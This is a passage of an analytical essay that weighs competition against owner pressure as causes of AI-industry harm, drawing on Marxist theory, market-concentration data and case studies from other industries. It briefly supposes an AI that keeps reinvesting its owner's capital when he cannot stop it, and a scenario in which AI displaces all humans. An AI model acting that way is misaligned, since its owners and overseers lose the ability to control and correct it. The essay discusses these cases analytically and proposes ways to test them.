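Palermo calls competition the enforcer of capital's laws. He argues that it only divides up profits that already exist, because those profits come from work that employers don't pay for. That argument depends on Marx's labour theory of value, which most economists reject. A weaker version rests only on the observation that investors expect to get back more than they put into a firm, and can take their money elsewhere if they don't.

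### Between classes and among firms

The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that property relations can create competition where there was little before. Peasants in much of France held their land securely, so they could grow their own food and sell whatever was left. Many English tenants held commercial leases and could lose the farm if a neighbour offered more rent, so they had to specialise and cut their costs. Other historians dispute how different the two countries were, but if Brenner is right, English farmers competed because of who owned the land and on what terms.

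In a later book, *The Economics of Global Turbulence* (2006), Brenner put more weight on rivalry. He attributed the fall in profits after the 1960s to manufacturers in the United States, Germany and Japan, which together produced more than they could sell at the old rate of profit. None wanted to leave the market, because each had already spent a great deal on its factories. Some other economists attributed the fall to the high wages that workers had won.

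Søren Mau (2023) combines the two kinds of relation in *Mute Compulsion*, named after Marx's phrase for pressure that works without violence or persuasion. Part of that pressure is vertical, between people who control what everyone needs to live and people who must work for them. The rest is horizontal, among firms competing for sales and among workers competing for jobs. Mau holds that neither kind reduces to the other. In his view, even rich owners are subject to capital's power, although they benefit from it and their employees mostly don't.

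Worker cooperatives have competitors but no capitalist in charge. If the engineers at firm A bought the company and ran it by vote, they would still have to borrow money for chips and match firm B's prices. Palermo (2019), in *Power*, argues that people in this position discipline themselves much as a boss would have, and he cites David McNally's remark that they "become their own capitalist". His argument may support the competitive-selection account more than he intends, since it suggests that new owners would behave like the old ones. He could answer that the lenders are still capitalists. Studying a cooperative with strong rivals and no debts would help show whether competition alone produces this behavior.

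Real cooperatives have more freedom than this suggests. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) compared Italian cooperatives with ordinary firms, both of which had to compete, and found that the cooperatives adjusted pay more and jobs less when business changed.

### When a practice serves the powerful

Critics of the industry often explain a practice by who benefits from it. For instance, they may say that employers monitor workers because monitoring keeps workers weak. Philosophers call this a functional explanation because it explains a practice by its effects. Such explanations seem to reverse cause and effect, since a practice's effects come after it.

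G. A. Cohen defended such explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He pointed out that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. It was already true that hollow bones would help before any bird had them, so the explanation doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one. Cohen also thought that a naturalist before Darwin could have had good evidence for the explanation without knowing how such bones had come about.

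Jon Elster replied in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982) that an explanation of this kind fails in the study of society unless someone can describe the mechanism. Otherwise the benefit may be an accident. For example, AI companies probably gain when people who fear human extinction quarrel with people who worry about present harms, but that doesn't show that the companies started the quarrel or that it continues because it benefits them.

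Selection can supply the mechanism, as in Cohen's own example of the growth of factories. If large factories produce more cheaply, they will tend to survive competition, even if no owner understood why size was an advantage. Elster accepted that market selection had the right form, but he doubted that markets stay the same long enough for it to work. The careless tutor companies needed nineteen years to win half the market, and the market could change in that time.

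Workplace monitoring is an example of what else the explanation requires. Suppose a town has ten warehouse employers, and AI software that tracks workers' movements costs an employer 5 a year. If one employer installs it, its workers become afraid to organise, and wages across the town fall enough to save each of the ten employers 1 a year.

| | Saving on wages | Cost of software | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
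| The employer that installs it | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Each of the other nine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten together | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The software benefits employers as a group, but the firm that installs it falls behind the other nine, so market selection would eliminate the software. Monitoring can spread through the market only if it benefits the particular firm that adopts it, perhaps by cutting that firm's own wage bill by 7.

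An investor who owned all ten warehouses, however, would gain 5 from the first installation and could replace managers who refused to install the software. Selection by investors can therefore spread practices that selection by customers would remove, provided that the same people own many of the rivals. Some rival AI companies share an investor. Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. This gives Microsoft a reason to favour practices that help both companies, though it isn't evidence that Microsoft has done so.

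A critic who says that warehouses monitor workers to keep them weak would have to show that firms with monitoring software grow faster or attract more investment, and that this advantage comes from the workers' weaker position rather than, say, from fewer lost parcels. One test would be to compare warehouses that use the same software, some of which have union contracts that forbid managers to use its data to set pay or punish anyone. If only the warehouses without such contracts gained an advantage, the functional explanation would look strong. If the unionised warehouses gained just as much, a benefit such as fewer lost parcels would be a better explanation.

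### Moloch or capitalism?

Writers on AI risk seldom use Marx's vocabulary. In May 2023, Carrigan, in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse…*, complained that Max Tegmark had avoided the subject of capitalism in a podcast interview and had instead blamed Moloch for tricking companies into a dangerous race. Carrigan noticed that Tegmark sometimes used the name as a synonym for capitalist competition and sometimes as if Moloch were a real force. He found this odd in someone so committed to reason, who could have turned to political economy or even ordinary economics.

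Carrigan's complaint is partly fair, because blaming Moloch gives people no obvious reason to ask who owns the companies or what their investors expect. But Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch also covered arms races and starving rats, and "capitalism" is a poor name for what those have in common with business. Carrigan is probably also taking the metaphor too literally, since people say that the market punished a company without believing that the market has a mind.

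The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote about AI and capitalism in a cover story for the winter 2024 issue of *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine. He argued that the quarrel between people who fear extinction and people who worry about present harms hides a deeper division between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more humane. Some readers objected that the Soviet Union had also built dangerous weapons.

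Lovely's 2026 book, *Obsolete*, gives rivalry a larger place. *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* summarises what he calls the Alignment Polycrisis, which has four layers. The first two are the familiar problems of getting a machine to do what people want and of people wanting the right things. The third is economic, because unregulated competitors will align their systems only as far as this helps them compete. The fourth is geopolitical. Lovely thinks that people often invoke foreign enemies cynically, but that the resulting fear leads to a real race.

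He also calls the attempt to replace human labour an "inequality engine" that serves shareholders. In his view, then, owners choose the goal, and rivalry limits how carefully companies pursue it. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review from September 2026, emphasises the owners' role. It describes obsolescence in Lovely's book as a problem of political economy, and the article's introduction calls for taking on the industry's concentrated power. Doing so might change the goal, but if it left several smaller companies competing to sell the same kind of AI, the problem in Lovely's third layer would remain.

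### How rivalry can concentrate wealth

Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), describes more exactly how competition and ownership could work together. He represents plaintiffs in several cases against AI companies, so he is not neutral. He accepts that AI brings some new risks as a technology but thinks its main function is to concentrate capital. In his account, employers want to cut staff before their competitors do, but a company that replaces its experts with AI ends up selling something that any competitor with the same software can produce.

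Suppose ten law firms charge 100 for a certain kind of case. They pay their lawyers 60 and keep 40 as profit. An AI company offers to do the work for 20.

| | Price of a case | Cost | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm uses AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The first firm to switch | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All ten have switched | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| A firm that refuses after the rest have switched | 30 | 60 | −30 |

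Each firm has good reason to switch, but all ten end up with less profit than before. Butterick calls this a poisoned chalice. Who benefits depends on how many companies sell the AI. A single supplier could raise its fee from 20 to nearly 30 and take most of the firms' remaining profit. If many suppliers competed, the fee would fall, and the clients, who already pay 70 less, would save even more. Competition among the law firms therefore makes the AI company rich only if it has few competitors.

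Butterick takes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only growers with plenty of capital could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. The small growers could have kept picking by hand if they had faced no rivals, and cheap loans would probably have let more of them buy the machine. Congress also made picking by hand more expensive when it ended a programme for Mexican farm workers in 1964.

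In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compared AI with two other impersonal systems, markets and bureaucracies. People in the AI industry joke that a language model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, behind a friendly mask. Farrell and Shalizi replied that markets and bureaucracies are such monsters too, and that people have lived among them for centuries. A market condenses what millions of people know and want into prices, and a bureaucracy condenses their lives into categories on a form. Both do things that no individual could, and both can treat people inhumanly without anyone intending it.

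Their comparison is a problem for anyone who thinks that capital and competition together explain all structural harm. A benefits office has no shareholders or competitors, but it can still refuse to help a person whose circumstances don't fit its form, and with AI it could refuse many more people in a day.

### Is the dispute only about words?

If owners' demands take effect through competition, the two sides may be answering different questions. Alan Garfinkel gives an example of how easily this happens in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocers.

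The question of why OpenAI cut its testing is ambiguous in the same way. It can be about what had changed between 2023 and 2025, and the obvious answer is that OpenAI had stronger rivals. It can also be about something that had stayed much the same, namely that developers compete for profit when they could compete to have the best safety record. The obvious answer to that question is that investors pay for growth.

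But the division isn't so neat, because ownership can change too. On 31 March 2025, less than two weeks before the *Financial Times* reported the shorter tests, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank. SoftBank could contribute much less if OpenAI didn't restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. Testing had probably been shrinking for some time by then, so the deal may not have contributed. Still, OpenAI faced new demands from investors as well as new rivals, and we can't tell from the date alone which mattered more.

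Competition can also help to explain why developers pursue profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a profit-making arm in 2019 because it didn't expect donations to pay for enough computing. A believer in competitive selection would say that OpenAI needed the computing to keep up with Google, while a Marxist would point out that the investors who paid for it wanted a return. Both are right. A laboratory that had refused such money might now be too small for its testing to attract attention.

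Even if each side were right about its own question, they could still disagree about whether the harm requires both competition and pressure from owners, or whether either is enough. Marx's description of competition as carrying out capital's laws suggests that both are needed, since owners' demands would have less force in a firm without rivals. But owners can also dismiss a cautious manager or refuse to invest more. If those threats are enough to cause the harm, a monopoly would go on doing it.

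The two sides could also disagree about whether it matters that companies compete for profit. Nonprofit laboratories might race for prestige, and states for military advantage. If they took the same shortcuts as companies, private ownership would explain why companies race for money but not why racing is dangerous. If a race for prestige left more time for testing than a race for profit, the critics would be right that the profit motive matters, even though both races involved rivals.

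## What each account predicts

In this section, the combined account is the version in which AI harm requires both rivalry and pressure from owners. To test it, researchers need cases in which one cause disappears and the other stays. The first two rows of the table below describe such cases, and the last two describe changes that affect everyone.

| Change | Political-economy account | Competitive-selection account | Combined account | Do the predictions conflict? |
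|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals disappear but private owners stay | Harm continues, because the owners still want profit | Harm falls, because the remaining firm has slack | Harm falls, because owners' demands have less force | Yes |
| Private ownership ends but rivals stay | Harm falls if the new owners answer to the people at risk | Harm continues, because the new owners face the same rivals | Harm falls, unless lenders demand the same return | Yes |
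| A common rule binds every rival | Harm falls, provided that the industry doesn't write the rule | Harm falls, and firms trapped in a race welcome the rule | Harm falls, but firms resist a rule that cuts their joint profits | Mostly shared, but they conflict over how firms respond |
| AI replaces most labour | Workers lose power, and owners gain control and keep it | Workers lose power, and in the strong version owners lose control too | Workers lose power, and owners grow richer but have less choice about how to use their capital | Shared for workers, in conflict for owners |

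Researchers testing the two accounts also have to specify which harm they are measuring. After a merger, a company might test its models for longer and pay its data labellers less. A safety researcher and a union organiser would then reach opposite verdicts on the merger, and both would be right, because they are judging different harms.

It would help to study the removal of rivals and the removal of private owners together, because one case alone can mislead.

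| What causes the harm | Harm after rivals disappear | Harm after private ownership ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership alone | Continues | Falls |
| Rivalry alone | Falls | Continues |
| Both are needed | Falls | Falls |
| Either is enough | Continues | Continues |

If corporate power and competition are each enough to cause the harm, neither a merger nor nationalisation will reduce it on its own, because each removes only one cause. Someone who studied only one of these changes would blame the cause that remained, which would be the owners after a merger or the rivals after nationalisation.

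The AI industry offers few cases of either kind, because concentration and rivalry are both high. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, pointed out that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Several of the ten are also each other's closest competitors. No frontier developer has a monopoly, and nearly all have investors who expect a return.

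Concentration and rivalry also tend to increase each other. When one company raises money for a larger data centre, its rivals must raise more too, and only firms with very rich backers can keep up. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects rivalry between states to have a similar effect, because a government that fears falling behind China will favour a few leading American firms. A researcher who found more harm in years of high concentration would probably find more rivalry in those years too.

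### Owners who no longer need workers

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the fear of losing control of AI distracts people from the older problem of who controls the people in charge of it. In his worst case, which he considers a tail risk, the United States and China exempt their AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. With government money and protection, the companies then buy up many of their suppliers and customers. A business that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around one company's AI can't easily go back, so the AI company can raise its price and take much of the profit, which economists call the hold-up problem. The AI company could even cut off a whole country, which would have the effect of a national strike.

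Carvalho's main argument is that owners who can do without workers would have little to fear from them, and so little reason to pay for schools, pensions or a basic income. He follows economists who hold that European elites shared wealth and power with poorer people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest. If machines do the work, a strike no longer stops production, and AI surveillance can make protest harder. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped to suppress further unrest. The state would also find little to tax if, for example, a family converted its car factory to make robots for its own estate and no longer sold anything.

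This scenario supports the political-economy prediction that owners keep control, but it starts partly because of rivalry between states. Carvalho also mentions that governments have promised pensions and health care they can't afford without faster growth, which they hope AI will provide. This pressure comes from neither owners nor rivals, so a public laboratory in a country without foreign rivals would face it too.

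Carvalho sets aside the possibility that people lose control of AI, so he assumes that the robots on the estate keep obeying the family. Someone who expects owners to lose control would dispute this assumption.

He also considers what would happen if anyone could build advanced AI cheaply, which seemed more likely to him after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. The leading developers would lose much of their market power, but employers could still replace their workers. In that case the harm would come from the ownership of capital in general, and breaking up the AI companies would not prevent it.

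One part of the scenario fits neither account well. If a program outperforms 85% of human programmers, fewer students will bother to learn programming, and the same program might outperform 95% of the next generation of programmers without having improved. People would become easier to replace no matter who owned the program.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how companies might come to need so few people. They expect AI to replace the staff of large office-based firms from the bottom up:

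1. The company hires fewer people for entry-level jobs.
2. It stops hiring them altogether and cuts back on other junior staff.
3. It lays off its most junior employees, perhaps during a recession, and begins to need fewer managers.
4. AI does almost every job.
5. Only the top executives remain.
6. The board replaces the executives as well.

Competition drives most of these steps, but shareholders also demand layoffs to increase earnings. In the last step, the board, which represents the owners, dismisses the chief executive, so managers lose control before owners do. Drago and Laine call this step speculative and think taste, local knowledge or skill at long-term planning might keep some human executives in their jobs.

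They then extend the argument to governments, making the same comparison to oil income as Kulveit and colleagues. In a blog post also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago quotes Laine's explanation that states and their people have had unusually similar interests since the industrial revolution because a strong state needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class. Drago thinks people would have only one to five years to change course once AI could do most work better and more cheaply than they can.

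Drago and Laine also explain why the rich would stay rich. Money is a poor way to get talent today, because an investor may fail to recognise a brilliant founder and a brilliant mathematician may refuse dull work at any salary. With AI, anyone who could pay for enough computers could run copies of the best system. People with capital could then turn it into skilled work, and people without it would lose their main way of catching up.

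Drago and Laine's argument is closest to a combined account, in which competition forces firms to automate and owners receive the gains. But in the worst outcome they imagine, economic and political incentives gradually favour AI over people until all humans die, including the owners. Whether owners win or lose depends on whether AI keeps serving them. The comparison with oil can't show whether it will, because oil doesn't make decisions.

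### Would owners lose control too?

In the strong version of the selection account, owners who make their own decisions fall behind owners who let AI decide. Suppose Ada and Ben each own capital worth 100. Ada reviews every large decision, and her capital grows 15% a year, while Ben leaves everything to AI, and his grows 20%.

| Year | Ada's capital | Ben's capital | Ada's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
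| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 405 | 619 | 40% |
| 30 | 6,621 | 23,738 | 22% |

After thirty years, Ada's share has more than halved, but she is 66 times as rich as when she began. If the law protects her property, she still controls everything she owns. But she loses in the competition for things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose in line with her and Ben's combined wealth, she could afford less than half as much land as at the start. She might also lose her property if Ben became rich enough to change the law.

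Ben's position depends on whether his AI still works for him. If it pays him whatever he asks for, he is the most powerful owner, as the political-economy account predicts. If it reinvests everything and he cannot stop it, he owns wealth he cannot spend. Selection favours the second outcome, since a company that pays Ben nothing can grow faster than one that pays him.

Faster growth under AI is therefore not enough to prove the strong selection account. The law would also have to fail to protect people like Ada, and Ben's AI would have to stop serving him. Even the growth advantage is uncertain, because Ada's reviews might catch mistakes that cost more than the delay.

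### What to look for in delegation

The decisions that companies keep for people could provide early evidence. The number of tasks they give to AI is a poor measure, because both accounts predict that it will rise. If owners hand over pricing and hiring but still choose the directors, set the dividends and decide when to shut a system down, their conduct fits the political-economy account. The strong selection account predicts that owners will give up those decisions too, and that companies that refuse will lose customers or investors.

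Researchers could compare banks that use the same AI model to assess loans but differ in whether a person must approve large ones. If the banks without this requirement grew faster, that would be some evidence of selection against human control. But researchers would also need to know whether the owners of those banks could still overrule the AI. The best evidence would come from an owner who tried, for example by ordering the system to leave a profitable market. If it left, she was still in control, even if she rarely gave orders.

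Delegation can also move power from one company to another. A participant in the expert survey imagined people handing more and more decisions to tools from the same two AI companies, giving those companies more influence. If a bank's managers did this, they would lose some control to the AI companies' owners. Evidence that managers delegate more therefore doesn't by itself show that owners in general are losing control.

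### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which researchers question the same people several times and show them one another's anonymous answers so that they can reconsider. It covered 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

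Two of the 24 risks resemble the two causes in this dispute.

| | Competitive dynamics | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Probability of catastrophe without new measures | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| 95% confidence interval for that probability | 12.0% to 21.6% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Probability of catastrophe with practical, cost-effective measures | 7% | 11% |

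The experts considered the two risks about equally severe, but they expected practical measures to reduce the risk from the race more. Starting figures can't explain this difference. The researchers warn that risks with high starting figures have more room to fall, but power centralization started higher and fell less. Perhaps the experts were thinking mainly of safety measures. One wrote that such measures "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust moves slowly. The difference may also reflect who answered, since not all the experts rated both risks.

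The definitions make the ratings hard to use as evidence about causes. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so it treats rivalry as a cause of harm. It defines power centralization as a concentration of power that results from AI. An expert who believed that concentrated ownership caused the race would have had no obvious place to say so.

The panel may also have been more worried than most experts, because some of its members volunteered and all of them specialised in AI risk. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But even a representative panel would have had to judge from an industry in which rivalry and concentration are both high. Surveying 2,000 experts instead of 272 would have measured the average opinion more precisely,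 but it would not have added any cases in which one of the causes was missing.

### What companies admit

Several of the same researchers then looked for the 24 risks in companies' public documents (*Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They chose the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They searched 539 annual reports and other documents for passages about AI, used a language model to classify the passages, and had people check the results. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

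Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI and 35 acknowledged AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. None acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics. For the 1,000 largest, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 0.0% acknowledged power centralization and 0.9% acknowledged competitive dynamics, but this difference comes from one company in the random sample, where each company represents nine of the 1,000.

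The 100 largest companies included 13 that build general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, and 11 of these also acknowledged discrimination. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded. OpenAI's clause about rivals that release high-risk systems suggests that the study would have found more about the race if it had included these two companies.

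Either account can explain why companies say so little. A firm with great market power has good reason not to describe it in documents that antitrust authorities will read, and a firm in a race would not want to tell customers that it is hurrying. Saeri and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that companies report what threatens their own finances and neglect harm to other people. Even if a company said it was in a race, that would not settle which account is right, because it could be saying so to excuse its own conduct.

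The documents also provide little evidence about delegation. At least 96 of the 100 largest companies use AI in their operations or products, but only four acknowledged that people might lose control over decisions as a result. Those four may delegate no more than the others. To find out, researchers would have to ask each company which decisions it reserves for people, then check a few years later which companies had grown and which decisions people still made.

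## Does harm fall when firms have fewer rivals?

The competitive-selection account predicts that an AI company with fewer rivals will do less harm, while the political-economy account predicts little change. To test these predictions, we need to know how many rivals AI companies have, which depends on whether they sell chips, cloud computing, models or applications.

### How concentrated is AI?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

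The table's shares for chips and cloud computing come from the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Those for generative AI come from Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). The last column gives the lowest HHI consistent with the shares.

| Layer | Market shares in 2023 | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for AI (GPUs) | Nvidia 90% | at least 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest companies 74% together | at least 1,825 |
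| Generative AI | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | at least 2,470 |

Microsoft's generative AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Counting the two companies as one gives them 69% of the market and raises the HHI to at least 4,810.

The OECD gives no market shares for applications, such as an assistant inside an office program. It warns that companies with popular software can bundle AI with it or make their own assistant the default. A small company can easily write an application, but it may struggle to reach customers.

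According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%, though a customer's bill may still rise because AI agents use far more text per task. The OECD still calls the market for models highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

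### The case against a natural monopoly

Some legal scholars expect a single company to take over the market for models. Training a model is expensive but running it is cheap, so one company might serve everybody at a lower cost than two could. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. A company with a popular model also collects more data from users, which could make the model better and attract still more users.

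Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that a company can follow the leader cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million two years later. Extra computing also improves the leader's model only modestly. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of the computing used in training. With a tenth of the leader's computing, a follower's error would be about 12% higher, because 10^0.05 is about 1.12.

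They also think user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check. Success depends more on designing good problems than on having many users. Customers also have different tastes, and some pay for two models because one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

The argument about followers has held up well so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But following may not stay cheap. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled every year. If a leader spends $100 million today, a follower can match that model for $50 million in eight months, but by then the leader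 is spending about $212 million on the next one. The follower pays about a quarter as much as the leader, but its spending also triples every year, so some followers will eventually run out of money.

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models and concede that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated. AI Now's argument about corporate power depends mainly on those two markets, so both arguments could be right.

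### Few firms can compete fiercely

Even two firms can compete hard if customers see little difference between their products. Suppose each can supply a service for 10 and customers would pay up to 50. If one charges 50, the other can charge 49 and take all the customers. The first then charges 48, and the price keeps falling until it is close to 10. Korinek and Vipra thought the market for models resembled this in 2024. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 55% of the time, and many observers believed prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

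The lead has also changed often, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then led in turn up to June 2026, half of them for no more than about seven weeks.

Epoch AI counts models, not companies, and it counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI held the lead from September 2024 to October 2025 except for about two weeks, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. In several lead changes during that period, one OpenAI model overtook another. A monopolist that improved its product every two months would produce a similar count.

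Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI repeatedly released updates soon after another company had overtaken it. This is better evidence of rivalry, and the HHI can't capture it because it measures how the market is divided, not how much a company would lose by falling slightly behind.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's history is the closest thing in AI to a test of how rivalry affects a firm whose owners stay the same. According to Goldstein and Salib, Google was the obvious candidate to monopolise AI in 2017, since it had invented the transformer and had plenty of money and computers. It announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't release it for general use. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release and left that year to found their own company. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had turned them down,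 at least once saying that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red". The company announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. *Bloomberg* reported in April that one employee who had tested Bard called it a pathological liar, and that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

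Google's founders controlled most of its shareholder votes throughout, so a change of owners can't explain its hurry to release a chatbot. The timing strongly suggests that a rival caused it, as the competitive-selection account predicts. It is less clear that Google had held back out of caution, because a chatbot also threatened its search business. If a chatbot would bring in 10 a year but take 15 away from search, Google would lose 5 by releasing it. Once a rival's chatbot had taken the 15 anyway, Google would gain 10 by releasing its own. A company that cared nothing about safety would therefore also have held back at first and released a chatbot after its rival did.

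Chatbots had also improved since 2021, and ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted one despite its mistakes. Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 or 2024 even without competition, though probably not in such a hurry. Its earlier restraint protected the public only from chatbots, while during the same years it was collecting huge amounts of personal data to sell advertising.

### Advertising without close rivals

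Facebook's history suggests that a company can do more harm after its rivals fade. In a 2019 article, the antitrust scholar Dina Srinivasan argued that Facebook first won users from MySpace partly by promising more privacy. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends, but it retreated when users protested. In 2014, after MySpace had collapsed, Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites to choose their advertisements. Srinivasan thinks it could do this because dissatisfied users no longer had a comparable alternative.

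This is what critics of corporate power would expect, but again more than one thing had changed. Facebook had gone public in 2012, so it had new investors to satisfy, although Mark Zuckerberg kept voting control. People had moved to smartphones, and better software had made tracking more profitable. Facebook also faced strong competition for advertisers' money, especially from Google, even if it faced little for users.

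Many small advertising companies also tracked people across the web, even though they had plenty of rivals, so this kind of surveillance doesn't require a monopoly. Tracking earns money from advertisers however many rivals a company has, and most users can't tell how much they are tracked.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

There are too few AI companies to separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of other changes, but other industries have thousands of companies. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage that can't compete on price can attract them by being lenient, which is illegal.

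Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors passed more cars. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gave them a motive to cheat, although the higher pass rate could have an innocent explanation if garages cluster in areas where people own cleaner cars. In 2002, Thomas Hubbard had found that drivers in California were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Even a small increase in leniency matters in a sample as large as Bennett's, where one extra pass in every hundred tests would let through 280,000 cars.

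A garage with no competitors gains much less by cheating, since drivers have to use it anyway. In this case, rivalry does seem to produce the harm.

Some carmakers cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the maker's market share and the number of similar competing cars. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer. People near the road breathed the exhaust, while Volkswagen buyers got cars that performed well.

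### Hospitals with and without competition

Competition had the opposite effect in English hospitals after 2006, when the government began to let patients choose between hospitals and paid a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many alternatives nearby to hospitals with few. If competition saves lives, death rates should have fallen more after the reform where patients had more hospitals to choose from.

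Across roughly 130 hospitals that treated heart attacks, a 10% lower HHI, a measure of market concentration, was associated with about 3% fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. If 150 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hospitals did not spend more to achieve this. Critics objected that people having a heart attack don't shop around, since an ambulance takes them to a nearby hospital. Gaynor and colleagues used these deaths as a sign of how well a hospital was run in general, which is reasonable but indirect.

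Under an earlier reform, in the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from public health authorities and could negotiate prices. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates from heart attacks but shorter waiting times. The health authorities could easily see waiting times, but death rates were hard to see because nobody published them for most of the decade.

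Fixed prices lead firms to compete on whatever customers notice and value, which may or may not be safety. Many economists attribute the difference to fixed prices, since hospitals that have them can compete only on quality. But a garage that can't cut its price also competes on quality, which for its customers means leniency.

### Why competing banks gamble

Competition can weaken a firm's reasons to avoid disaster. Suppose a bank's future business is worth 50 to its owners as long as the bank survives. The bank can make risky loans that have an even chance of earning 20 or ruining it. The owners' expected gain is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15, so they refuse. If new competitors reduce the value of the future business to 5, the expected gain becomes 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the owners make the loans.

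Uninsured depositors might notice the danger and demand higher interest or withdraw their money, but insured depositors have little reason to check. In 1990 Michael Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. Jiang, Levine and Lin later studied American states' removal of barriers to out-of-state banks, which happened at different times, and found that banks facing more new competition became riskier and lowered their lending standards.

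John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued in 2005 that banks with market power may be less safe, because they can charge higher interest, which may lead borrowers to take bigger risks to repay. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013) compared banks in 79 countries and found that competition increased fragility more where deposit insurance was generous. This fits the idea that customers who are protected from losses stop punishing firms for risking them.

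### Does competition make people worse?

Competition might also change people's morals directly, rather than through the customers they are trying to win. In one experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Later experiments with different designs gave mixed results.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition changes how morally people behave. Each experiment had one group that competed and one that didn't. All of them used real money, and none deceived the participants. About half of the designs measured cheating, and most of the others measured gifts to charity or to other participants. The organisers then assigned 18,123 people at random to the 45 designs.

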